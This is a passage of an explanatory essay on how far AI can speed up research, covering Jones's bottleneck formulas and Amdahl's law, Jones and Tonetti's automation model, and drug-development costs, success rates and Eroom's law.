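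If it lasted, a gain of 1.44 times would raise productivity growth from 1.8% a year to about 2.6%. Jones calculates that after 150 years at that rate, people would be about 50 times richer than today. But the formula gives only the initial jump. If ideas get harder to find as a field advances, as they seem to in chip-making and the economy as a whole, later gains will be smaller.

### Where Amdahl's law comes in

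As θ goes to minus infinity, tasks can no longer replace one another at all, and *b* approaches 1. The formula becomes

gain = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/λ)

This is Amdahl's law, with the machines' share of spending in place of the faster stage's share of time. At *s* = 1/3, research can go at most 1.5 times as fast.

Jones describes Amdahl's law as the case where θ = −1, which is also correct if the team doesn't move money between tasks. Suppose θ = −1 and the machine tasks become free. If the team keeps spending the same amount on the human tasks, the pace rises to 1.5 times its original level, as in Amdahl's law. If it also moves the saved third of its budget to the human tasks, it does 1.5 times as much human work, and the pace rises to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times. Moving money, a simple way to reorganise research, accounts for a large part of the gain here.

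Jones's formula measures progress per dollar rather than per unit of time, so a slow task that costs almost nothing has almost no weight in it. In the imaginary coating laboratory, the ageing test took most of the cycle time, but keeping a sample in a chamber costs little. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating a laboratory's throughput and cost per success than for predicting how soon any one project will finish.

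### When machines take over human tasks

Better machines run into a ceiling because people still do the rest of the work. The ceiling rises if machines also take over some of that work. If people keep only a fraction ρ (rho) of the tasks they do now, and machines are infinitely good at everything else, the gain is

ceiling = (ρ × (1 − *s*))^(−1/*b*)

With *s* = 1/3, the results are:

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | θ = −0.5 | θ = −1 | θ → −∞ (Amdahl's law) |
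|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 3,375 | 225 | 15 |

At θ = −1, automating a quarter of the human tasks raises the ceiling more than any improvement in what machines already do. The bottleneck parameter, θ, also matters more as automation spreads. With no new automation, the three values of θ give ceilings that differ by a factor of about two, but at 90% automation they differ by a factor of more than 200. Forecasts for a world where AI does most research therefore depend heavily on θ.

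These ceilings assume infinitely good machines, and real machines would fall well short of that. Suppose machines already do half of all research tasks and then start doing 90% of the rest. By Jones's full formula, with θ = −1, machines 100 times better than today's would raise the pace of research by a factor of 59, and machines 10 times better would raise it by a factor of 14.

Automation can also raise the pace of research less than hoped if the machines don't improve. If machines took over every human task but kept only their present advantage over people, the pace would rise by a factor of 2.25. If they were no cheaper than the people they replaced, it wouldn't rise at all.

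Jones counts AI as "transformative" if it makes progress ten times faster. At θ = −1, that requires machines to take over about half of the human tasks. Machines that could do only a third of them would fall short, however capable they were.

### From research to the whole economy

Jones points out that the economy also has bottlenecks, so slow sectors hold back overall growth just as slow tasks hold back a research project. Faster research in one field therefore doesn't make the whole economy grow at the same rate.

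*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, takes this idea from the economist William Baumol. He observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower sectors grow. Growth then depends on whatever is essential but hard to improve. In the paper's model, automation spreads at a rate fixed in advance, and machines don't get better at the tasks they already do. Growth can still explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

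In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) model machines and people as improving at different rates, and try to measure those rates from American data since 1950. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so the cheaper one does the work. Between tasks, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, which means stronger bottlenecks than Benjamin Jones's 0.5.

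For their calculation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines had done in each decade, which no statistics office records. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated at different dates. By this measurement, which they call "heroic", the automated share for private business as a whole rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

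They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. They estimated that if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) would have disappeared. Machines would have made a few tasks so cheap that further improvements hardly mattered. Most past gains therefore came from using improving machines on more and more tasks.

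In this model, automating a task adds nothing at first, because a firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. The share of growth due to automation therefore depends on whether those later improvements count. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, put the share at "around half".

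The 87% estimate is also sensitive to the choice of σ. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. If tasks were automated at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. The qualitative result is plausible, but the 87% depends on ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly tasks were automated in the past.

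### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth. In their simulation, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. This feedback speeds up growth, but the tasks that humans still do limit how much.

In the first scenario, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. For about 75 years, it hardly matters whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% will always need people, because the economy is still far from automating the other 97%.

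In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Real incomes can't be infinite, so the date is best read as the point where the model breaks down. Even in this extreme case, the weak links delay the growth explosion by about four decades.

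Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary, and its numbers have changed. In the January 2026 version, the gap between machines and other sources of productivity was at least five percentage points a year. Charles Jones's slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show a faster version of the second scenario, in which growth reaches 13%.

### Can people reorganise around the weak links?

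Both scenarios keep σ at 0.3 for decades. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) doubts that the past is a good guide. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at the same rate on every task, but Coey expects companies to aim their research at the tasks that hold them back, since those are the most valuable to fix.

Coey's criticism of the equations is fair, but it applies less to the data, because companies have always had a reason to reduce their worst bottlenecks, and the measured pace of automation since 1950 already includes their efforts. The criticism would change the forecast only if AI made those efforts more successful than before. Coey thinks it might, by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, but concedes that the evidence so far is mostly anecdotal.

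Coey also objects to the assumption that each task is done entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. If people use AI to do a bottleneck task better, the task speeds up even though people still do it. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by only 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection to fit the low values in their data. A scientist who learned twice as much from the same number of experiments would break that assumption, as would a design tool that halved the rounds of testing.

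Firms can also reorganise by changing which steps they group together. Demirer and colleagues show that giving AI a whole chain of steps can make sense even if a person would do one of them relatively better. A firm that assigns each task separately would miss this gain.

But early success at reorganising may not last. *AI and Scale* (2026) models firms that must pay a fixed cost to train an AI system before using it, with numbers from computer vision, the automatic analysis of images. In this model, AI spreads quickly, reaching firms with 60% of American employment by 2035. As it spreads, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI falls from above one to below one. AI would replace people easily at first, but the remaining human work would later become a bottleneck. If research follows the same path, today's easy gains are a poor guide to σ in ten years.

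### Is automation about to speed up?

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but not its timing. In a July 2026 post about a talk by Charles Jones, the blogger predicted growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Nearly all of the difference comes from assumptions about robots. The blogger expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and reads Jones's slow scenario as putting them in the 2040s or later.

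The post rightly points out that Jones and Tonetti's series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many different tasks. If such systems have changed the trend, a model fitted to the old one will miss the change. The second scenario allows for a faster trend, but that trend comes from the computer industry's past.

The blogger's evidence for a break is mainly that AI can complete increasingly long tasks on a computer, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The blogger claims that the same pattern will hold for physical work, which is a much bigger claim. Rewiring an old building and writing software are different problems, and AI could improve at one years before it improves at the other.

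The post also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is true in Jones and Tonetti's model, where growth explodes once machines can do everything, whatever σ is, but in practice something else can run short. The blogger expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and σ would then determine how much an energy shortage slows growth. Laboratory work would also be limited by the time cells take to grow, even with a perfect robot technician.

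### How strong are the bottlenecks in research?

Economists estimate σ for ordinary production by looking at how firms or industries change their mix of labour and capital when wages and prices change. Jones and Tonetti took their 0.3 from a survey of many such studies. The survey's average was 0.5 after correcting for journals' preference for striking results, and fell to 0.3 only after favouring certain kinds of data and methods. Other recent estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite range from 0.4 to 0.7.

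These studies measure how easily capital replaces labour, but the model depends on how easily one task replaces another. When wages rise, firms use more machines partly by giving them new tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the published estimates as upper limits on σ.

They also note that chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper.

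None of this is based on measurements of research. Jones and Tonetti assume in their simulation that producing ideas involves the same bottlenecks as producing everything else, but a drug trial and a car factory may differ a lot in how well speeding up one task can make up for slowness in another.

Benjamin Jones has a more direct source for θ. In 2019, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. However, they compared teams made up of different people, so their estimates measure how far a strong researcher can make up for a weaker colleague. Jones uses them to predict how far a strong machine can make up for a slow experiment, which could be quite different.

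Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, address the question about machines more directly. They estimated how easily research equipment and researchers replace each other in the United States, using patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to measure output. Their estimate of σ is 0.7 to 0.8, which is still below one but well above the 0.5 that Benjamin Jones uses. Using their range in his formula, with *s* = 1/3, raises the ceiling for infinitely good machines from 2.25 to between 3.9 and 7.6. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the ceiling would be 1.8.

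The higher figure has its own problems. It comes from one country's yearly totals, counts patents, which vary enormously in value, and lumps microscopes, buildings and computers together. It is also an elasticity between capital and labour, so by Jones and Tonetti's reasoning the elasticity between tasks could be lower. The studies all estimate σ to be below one, which implies some limit on what better machines can do alone, but the size of that limit is still uncertain and could be closer to two times or to eight.

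Benjamin Jones suggests checking θ against experience. Inverting the matrix for a large statistical analysis would take a lifetime by hand, but a computer does it in about a minute. Economists depend on such analyses, yet economics doesn't seem to have advanced dramatically faster since computers began doing them. This is consistent with strong bottlenecks, though nobody has a good measure of how fast economics advances.

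An experiment would be a better test. Jones proposes breaking a research problem into tasks, giving different teams different amounts of help with each, and measuring how much faster they reach the result. If ten times more help with analysis barely changed the finishing date while experiments stayed slow, θ would be strongly negative in that field.

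## Where do the years and the money go in drug development?

Amdahl's law and the economists' formulas require accurate shares of time and money, and most of the shares so far were guesses. Drug development has benchmarks for every stage because large drug companies pool their records.

The standard figures come from *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010). According to Kimmitt and Vieira's *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (2020), Paul's team used data from 13 large companies and internal data from the drug company Eli Lilly. The first three stages, from the search for hits to lead optimisation, make up discovery. Costs are in millions of dollars.

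| Stage | Years | Success rate | Cost per project | Projects needed per launch | Direct cost per launch | Capitalised cost per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-to-hit | 1.0 | 80% | 1 | 24.3 | 24 | 94 |
| Hit-to-lead | 1.5 | 75% | 2.5 | 19.4 | 49 | 166 |
| Lead optimisation | 2.0 | 85% | 10 | 14.6 | 146 | 414 |
| Preclinical | 1.0 | 69% | 5 | 12.4 | 62 | 150 |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% | 15 | 8.6 | 128 | 273 |
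| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% | 40 | 4.6 | 185 | 319 |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% | 150 | 1.6 | 235 | 314 |
| Submission to launch | 1.5 | 91% | 40 | 1.1 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 13.5 | 4% | 264 | | 873 | 1,778 |

The number of projects comes from working backwards from launch. Since 91% of submissions succeed, a company needs about 1.1 submissions for each launch. Since 70% of Phase 3 drugs reach submission, it needs 1.6 drugs in Phase 3, and so on back to 24 projects at the start. IQVIA's *A new look at R&D productivity* applies the same method to 14 large companies.

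The direct cost of each stage per launch is the number of projects in that stage multiplied by the cost of each. Optimising one lead costs $10 million, a fifteenth of the cost of one Phase 3 project, but a company pays for almost 15 lead optimisations per launch. Lead optimisation therefore costs $146 million per launch, compared with $235 million for Phase 3. The capitalised cost also includes the return, at 11% a year, that the money could have earned elsewhere before the launch.

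The benchmark is old, and it starts after a target has been chosen. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder (2016), in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, point out that these figures exclude basic research and trials after approval. *Timelines of translational science* cites growing evidence that obstacles in basic research, which produces the targets, hold back the later stages. An AI system that found good targets sooner would save time that the table does not include.

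### Trials now take longer

IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies and sells health data, put the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025. Paul's team allowed 6.5 years for the three phases, or 8 with submission and review, so IQVIA's figure is two years longer even if it includes the review.

The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that clinical timelines had lengthened again after some years of improvement. The intervals between trials grew by three months, and trials as a whole took longer. Cancer trials enrolled patients faster than before, but they made up a larger share of the trials completing enrolment. The intervals between trials should be easier to shorten than the trials themselves, because they don't involve waiting for a disease to run its course.

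Older data point the same way. Schuhmacher's team cites an average of 6.4 years of clinical development for drugs approved between 2005 and 2009, and a median of 9.1 years for projects under way between 2008 and 2012. Part of the difference may come from comparing approved drugs with unfinished projects, some of which were probably slow because they were in trouble. FDA reviews, however, became faster.

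Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated the same quantities with data from 2000 to 2018. In this comparison, the months for each stage run from its start to the start of the next, and the costs are for one drug, excluding the cost of failures.

| Stage | Months, Paul | Months, Sertkaya | Success, Paul | Success, Sertkaya | Cost, Paul | Cost, Sertkaya |
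|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 18 | 17 | 54% | 60% | $15m | $7m |
| Phase 2 | 30 | 27 | 34% | 36% | $40m | $21m |
| Phase 3 | 30 | 26 | 70% | 66% | $150m | $89m |
| Submission and review | 18 | 16 | 91% | 88% | $40m | $3m |

The phases of clinical trials overlap. In Sertkaya's data, Phase 1 takes 28 months in total, but companies start Phase 2 after 17. The three phases and the review would take 116 months if each started only when the previous one ended, but with the overlap they take 86. Finishing the last Phase 1 trial sooner may therefore save no time if Phase 2 has already started.

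The two sets of success rates are close. Multiplying each set together gives a drug entering Phase 1 a 12% chance of approval by Paul's rates and 13% by Sertkaya's. McKinsey's *From linear gates to learning loops* also gives about 13%. Kimmitt and Vieira describe lower results, such as 7% for a group of about 30 companies between 2015 and 2017. Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers handle missing records. If a drug appears in Phase 3 but no database lists its Phase 2 trial, some researchers count it as having passed Phase 2, which raises the success rate, and others leave it out. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate of the three phases in almost every study.

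AI may be starting to change these rates. The IQVIA Institute sees early signs of higher success in AI-driven programmes. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that drugs discovered with AI have done better than others in Phase 1 but may not keep that advantage in later trials. Few have reached those trials, so it is too early to add an AI column to the table.

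### How much time could instant discovery save?

The speedup formula uses the duration of each stage to give a ceiling for each kind of improvement. The last column replaces the benchmark's 8 years of trials and review with IQVIA's 10, which brings the whole project to 15.5 years. If IQVIA's figure leaves out review, the ceilings in that column are slightly too high.

| Work that takes no time | Years saved | Speedup, 13.5-year project | Speedup, 15.5-year project |
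|---|---|---|---|
| Target-to-hit | 1 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| All discovery | 4.5 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| Everything before human trials | 5.5 | 1.69 | 1.55 |

Software that screens billions of compounds overnight speeds up the target-to-hit stage, which is only 7% of the total. This could save a year, but the three-month increase in the intervals between trials would cancel at least a quarter of that. Most of discovery is the slower work of making and testing new versions of a molecule, and an AI system has to shorten that work to get close to 1.5.

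If a company could do all its discovery instantly, the total time would fall by a third and patients would get the drug four and a half years earlier. The last row is out of reach because animals in a safety study need time to show harm. Sertkaya's figures give a lower ceiling for that row, 1.36, because they include only 31 months of work before human trials. Those months start when chemists synthesise the compound, so they leave out much of the early search.

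These ceilings apply to a single successful project and assume that success rates don't change. Comparing a company's gains from faster discovery with its gains from fewer failures requires a separate calculation.

### Why cost estimates differ so much

*Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) cites a review in which estimates of the cost per approved drug ranged from $161 million to $4.54 billion, with most below $1 billion. Most of this spread comes from people measuring different things.

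Reasonable estimates of what a new drug costs can differ fivefold depending on what they include. Sertkaya's team estimates that developing one successful drug costs $172.7 million on average, including trials after approval. Adding the cost of drugs that fail raises the figure to $515.8 million, and adding the cost of capital raises it to $879.3 million.

Failures make up about two thirds of the $515.8 million. They make up 70% of direct spending by Paul's figures, and about 75% according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of newer laboratory and computer models for testing drugs. A successful cancer drug costs $84.7 million to develop, the second-lowest figure among the 13 disease areas that Sertkaya's team examined. But the full cost is $1.2 billion, the second highest, because only 4.1% of cancer candidates get from preclinical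 work to approval and Phase 3 takes almost five years. Drugs for infections cost more than cancer drugs before failures are counted ($109.4 million), but their full cost is only $378.7 million because 15.5% of them succeed.

Estimates also depend on the data used. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues produced the best-known estimate, $2.6 billion per drug, from costs that companies reported confidentially. They put the three phases of trials at $339 million per drug, excluding the cost of failures. Sertkaya's team used prices from actual trial contracts and got $117 million. The two groups may have priced trials differently or looked at different trials. That is a more likely explanation for the gap than success rates and durations, which Sertkaya's team suggests as possible causes, because success rates can't affect a figure that leaves out failures.

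A drug's market also affects what its developers spend on trials. *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases*, which covers diseases that mainly affect poor countries, puts the cost of all three trial phases at $41 million for a simple new chemical drug, compared with $205 million in Paul's benchmark. The neglected-disease trials take longer and succeed somewhat more often, so neither time nor failure explains why they cost a fifth as much.

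Some estimates divide a company's entire research budget by the number of drugs it launches, as Schuhmacher's team did for 2006 to 2014. Novartis spent $72 billion and had 13 new drugs approved, or about $5.5 billion each. Abbott and its successor AbbVie spent $31 billion and had one approved. These totals include work that other studies leave out, such as finding new uses for old drugs, and Abbott and AbbVie's single approval in nine years was partly bad luck.

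The capitalised cost also depends on the interest rate. Sertkaya's team found published values for the industry's cost of capital between 8.1% and 14.5%, after inflation. Applied to Paul's benchmark, with nothing else changed, the lower rate gives a capitalised cost of about $1.5 billion and the higher rate gives about $2.2 billion, the figure a company would naturally prefer in a debate about drug prices.

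### Early spending is a bigger share than it looks

Work before human trials accounts for 7% of the money spent on the successful drug alone, in both Paul's figures and Sertkaya's. Including spending on failures raises that share to 32% in Paul's figures and 27% in Sertkaya's. Adding the cost of capital raises it to 46% and 40%, respectively.

Failures raise the share because a company has to pay for many early projects to get one launch. In Paul's benchmark, it pays for target-to-hit 24 times and for Phase 3 fewer than two times. The cost of capital raises it further because the company spends the early money long before it earns anything back. *Pharma R&D Productivity*, an online companion to a 2025 update of Paul's model, gives the formula:

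capitalised cost = direct cost × (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *r* is the yearly cost of capital and *t* is the number of years from the middle of the stage to launch. At 11% a year, a dollar spent on target-to-hit, 13 years before launch, counts as $3.88, while a dollar spent on Phase 3 counts as $1.33.

Trials take most of the time and direct spending, but discovery still accounts for a large part of the cost. Discovery, excluding the preclinical stage, makes up 38% of Paul's capitalised cost. *New Horizons* (2023), an industry view of generative AI in drug development, attributes a little under half of both investment and time to discovery once failures are counted.

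The evidence for these shares is weaker than their agreement suggests. Sertkaya's team had almost no direct data on spending before human trials, so they set it at 44.6% of clinical spending, a ratio from DiMasi's study. DiMasi's group had extrapolated that ratio, and an earlier study had found substantially lower early costs. The 27% share therefore depends on an assumed ratio, as does the rise to 40%.

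*Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* infers the cost of preclinical research from cases in which companies abandoned it. For small firms, it estimates $18.7 million per project. That is 49% of the total expected cost of $38 million, slightly above Paul's 46%. The total is low because it is the expected cost of one project on its first day, when the firm is sure to pay for the early work but will pay for trials only if the molecule gets that far. This makes it a better guide for a small firm deciding whether to begin.

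Discovery accounts for a large share of the cost, but speeding it up would not by itself save much of that money. Suppose discovery in Paul's benchmark took no time but cost the same. The launch would come four and a half years sooner, but the money spent on discovery would still be tied up through nine years of preclinical work, trials and review. The capitalised cost would fall by only $115 million, or 6%. If discovery instead took as long as before but cost nothing, the capitalised cost would fall by $674 million. AI could therefore save a company far more by replacing expensive laboratory work than by doing the same work sooner at the same price.

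### Rentosertib, stage by stage

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target, an enzyme named TNIK, and to design the molecule. The early dates below come from the company's account.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a target begins | about mid-2019 | |
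| Company chooses the molecule | about the end of 2020 | 18 months |
| First human dose | November 2021 | about 11 months |
| Phase 2 result | autumn 2024 | about 3 years |
| First Phase 3 patient | September 2026 | almost 2 years |
| Approval, if all goes well | 2029 or 2030 | 3 to 4 years |

In the small Phase 2 trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo. When Insilico announced the first Phase 3 patient in September 2026, the lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if things went well.

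Insilico took about 2.4 years to get from the start of the project to the first human dose. The benchmark is 5.5 years, not counting the time to find the target, so the company saved about 3.1 years, possibly more. If the expected dates hold, the whole project will take 10 to 11 years, compared with 13 to 14 if the early work had gone at the benchmark's pace. The faster start would therefore shorten the total by between a fifth and a quarter, a speedup of about 1.3 times.

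Rentosertib will take about 8 to 9 years from the first human dose to approval, roughly the same as Paul's benchmark and a little less than IQVIA's recent median. The wait between the Phase 2 result and the first Phase 3 patient lasted almost as long as all the work before human trials.

This is one project, and people talk about it because it went well. The comparison is with an average across many diseases, so it can't show how long the same drug would have taken without AI. The approval date is also only a hope, since a drug that enters Phase 3 typically has about a six in ten chance of reaching the market.

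Even if Insilico's molecule had been ready for its first volunteer in mid-2019, the same trials and review would have lasted until 2027 or 2028.

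## Does faster discovery or fewer failures do more for drug development?

Reducing failures cuts the cost of a new drug more than speeding up discovery does, and Phase 2 is the best place to reduce them. Several groups have reached this conclusion by taking a table of stages like the one from Paul's team, improving one figure at a time and recalculating the cost of a launch.

### Improving one stage at a time

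According to Paul's figures, a company has spent about $74 million on a drug by the end of Phase 2, and a failure there wastes all of it. With a higher success rate in Phase 2, the company needs fewer projects in that stage and in every earlier one to get one drug approved.

If the Phase 2 success rate rises from 34% to 50%, the company needs 3.1 drugs in Phase 2 for each launch instead of 4.6, and 17 projects at the start instead of 24. Spending up to the end of Phase 2 falls by 32%, while spending on Phase 3 and review stays the same. The capitalised cost per launch falls by 25%, from $1,778 million to about $1,325 million. Paul's team got the same result in their sensitivity analysis, and also found that a fall in the Phase 2 success rate to 25% would raise the cost to about $2.3 billion.

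The next table shows this calculation for every stage in Paul's benchmark. It gives the capitalised cost saved per launch, in millions of dollars, if one stage takes 20% less time, costs 20% less per project, or has 20% fewer failures (in Phase 2, a failure rate of 53% instead of 66%).

| Stage | 20% faster | 20% cheaper | 20% fewer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-to-hit | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| Hit-to-lead | 5 | 33 | 16 |
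| Lead optimisation | 19 | 83 | 23 |
| Preclinical | 15 | 30 | 68 |
| Phase 1 | 30 | 55 | 160 |
| Phase 2 | 64 | 64 | 396 |
| Phase 3 | 80 | 63 | 137 |
| Submission to launch | 54 | 10 | 34 |

Reducing failures in Phase 2 saves more than twice as much money as any other change. A failure in Phase 3 wastes more money, but Phase 3 has fewer failures to prevent. In the three discovery stages, cutting costs saves the most and speeding up the work saves the least. Raising the Phase 2 success rate from 34% to 37% would save as much as making all of discovery instant.

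In *AI in drug discovery*, Szalay describes the same pattern, using a 2021 analysis by Bender and Cortés-Ciriano. Szalay says 20% fewer failures at every step would halve the cost of a project. In Paul's benchmark the saving is smaller, about 39%, but still larger than almost any plausible saving from working faster.

In Joseph DiMasi's simulations, shortening every phase by 25% cut the capitalised cost by 16%, and shortening every phase by 50% cut it by 29%. Paul's benchmark gives similar figures, 17% and 31%. To save the same 31% through Phase 2 success alone, a company would have to raise its success rate in that phase from 34% to 56%, which would also be extremely difficult. But halving the length of every stage would also bring the drug to patients almost seven years sooner, a benefit that cost per launch doesn't measure.

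Roland, Fox and Baker, in *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D*, used figures from 14 large companies to estimate how a typical company's cost per approval changes as it moves up or down in the rankings. The typical cost was $2,629 million. Moving from the middle of the group to the best quarter in Phase 2 saved $383 million, compared with $276 million for Phase 3 and $246 million for Phase 1. Falling to the worst quarter in Phase 2 added $821 million. A company with a poor Phase 2 record therefore has far more to gain from improving it than a typical company does.

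*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by Andreas Bender, is the most recent study to conclude that fewer failures do more for drug development than faster discovery. Shaywitz, a co-author, writes in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that the team modelled equivalent improvements in speed, cost and success, and found that improving clinical success helped most, especially around Phase 2. An earlier paper also called *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (Bender and Cortés-Ciriano, 2021) had already argued that choosing the right compound matters more than speed or cost. Yet much AI work still goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, which Shaywitz compares to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, because researchers have plenty of data there.

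These studies differ somewhat in method, and several build on Paul's approach, so together they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be. But the result follows mostly from arithmetic, because any table with a low success rate after years of spending will give a similar one.

### When a higher success rate is bad news

Changing one stage at a time assumes that Phase 3 stays the same when Phase 2 success improves, but that may not be true, depending on why Phase 2 improved.

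Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase 2, and 25 of them work. If 23 of the good drugs and 11 of the bad ones pass, the success rate is 34%. If Phase 3 then identifies every drug correctly, its success rate is 68%. These rates are close to Paul's.

A company could raise its Phase 2 success rate to 50% by lowering its standards enough to pass all 25 good drugs and 25 bad ones. Phase 3 success would fall to 50%, and the company would pay for 16 more Phase 3 trials to gain two more drugs. It could also reach 50% in Phase 2 by starting with better candidates. If 46 of the 100 worked and the trials were as accurate as before, about 50 would pass and 42 of those would work, so Phase 3 success would rise to 84%. A perfect Phase 2 trial of the original 100 drugs would pass only 25, a lower success rate than the imperfect trial's 34%.

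Roland and colleagues show how much the timing of failures matters with a hypothetical company that gets 11% of its drugs from Phase 1 to approval, at a cost of $2.8 billion per approved drug. If stricter decisions in Phase 1 lead to more success later, the overall rate rises to 12% and the cost falls to $2.5 billion. If laxer decisions in Phases 1 and 2 lead to more failures in Phase 3, the overall rate can also rise to 12%, but the cost rises to $2.9 billion.

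The industry's usual financial models miss this. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, imagine two companies with the same costs, timelines and past success rates, one of which has invested in tools that make it unusually good at deciding which drugs to continue. Standard valuation methods have no way to credit that company for its better decisions. Scannell's remedy, as he explained to Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, is to split each success rate in two:

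chance of passing = (share of good drugs × chance that a good drug passes) + (share of bad drugs × chance that a bad drug passes)

With the two parts separate, a company can work out what a more accurate early trial would save later on.

### Eroom's law

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of R&D halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold fall overall. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues named the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) with "Moore" spelled backwards.

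The fall is strange because many research tools improved enormously. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. The number of compounds one chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s. Testing a library of compounds against a protein became ten times cheaper, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. If a shortage of compounds or genetic data had been the bottleneck, new drugs should have become much cheaper to develop.

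The decline stopped around 2010, and Scannell told Lubroth that the trend has been roughly flat since then. Scannell's essay in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* describes a modest rise, which came partly from companies developing more drugs for rare diseases. Each of these drugs counts as one approval, like any other, but has fewer patients.

### Why a slightly better test can beat a hundred times more compounds

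Scannell and Bosley attribute Eroom's law to a decline in how well the tests used to choose drugs predict what happens in patients. They treat drug discovery as a search for rare successes with an imperfect test. Each candidate has a true score, which is how well it would do in people, and a test score, which might come from a cell culture or a mouse. The test's predictive validity is the correlation between the two scores. At 1, the test ranks candidates in the order of how well they would do in people, and at 0 it is no better than picking at random.

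The company continues only with candidates that score above some threshold on the test. Screening more compounds lets it set a higher threshold and still have something left. What it wants to know is

share of chosen candidates that work = (share that pass the test and work) / (share that pass the test)

The table gives the share of chosen candidates that work, assuming that 1 candidate in 100 would work in people and that both scores follow a bell curve.

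| Correlation between test and patients | Company takes the top 1 in 1,000 | Company takes the top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 46% |

With a correlation of 0.3, screening 100 times as many compounds raises the share from 8% to 15%. Raising the correlation to 0.4 does almost as well without screening any more compounds. Scannell and Bosley found that a 0.1 increase in correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of compounds tested, although most people in drug discovery would consider that increase too small to notice. Screening more compounds still helps when the test is good, but not when it is useless.

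Adding weak tests is a poor substitute for using one good test. In one example, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, find one for every 70. A second test can even make the choice less accurate if it mostly repeats the first and poorly predicts results in patients.

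Scannell and Bosley suggest that tests got worse even as science got better because good tests fall out of use once they have produced good drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so companies used them to find effective treatments. Those drugs later became cheap generics, which left little profit in finding more. Research moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, where the tests are poor and nobody has better ones.

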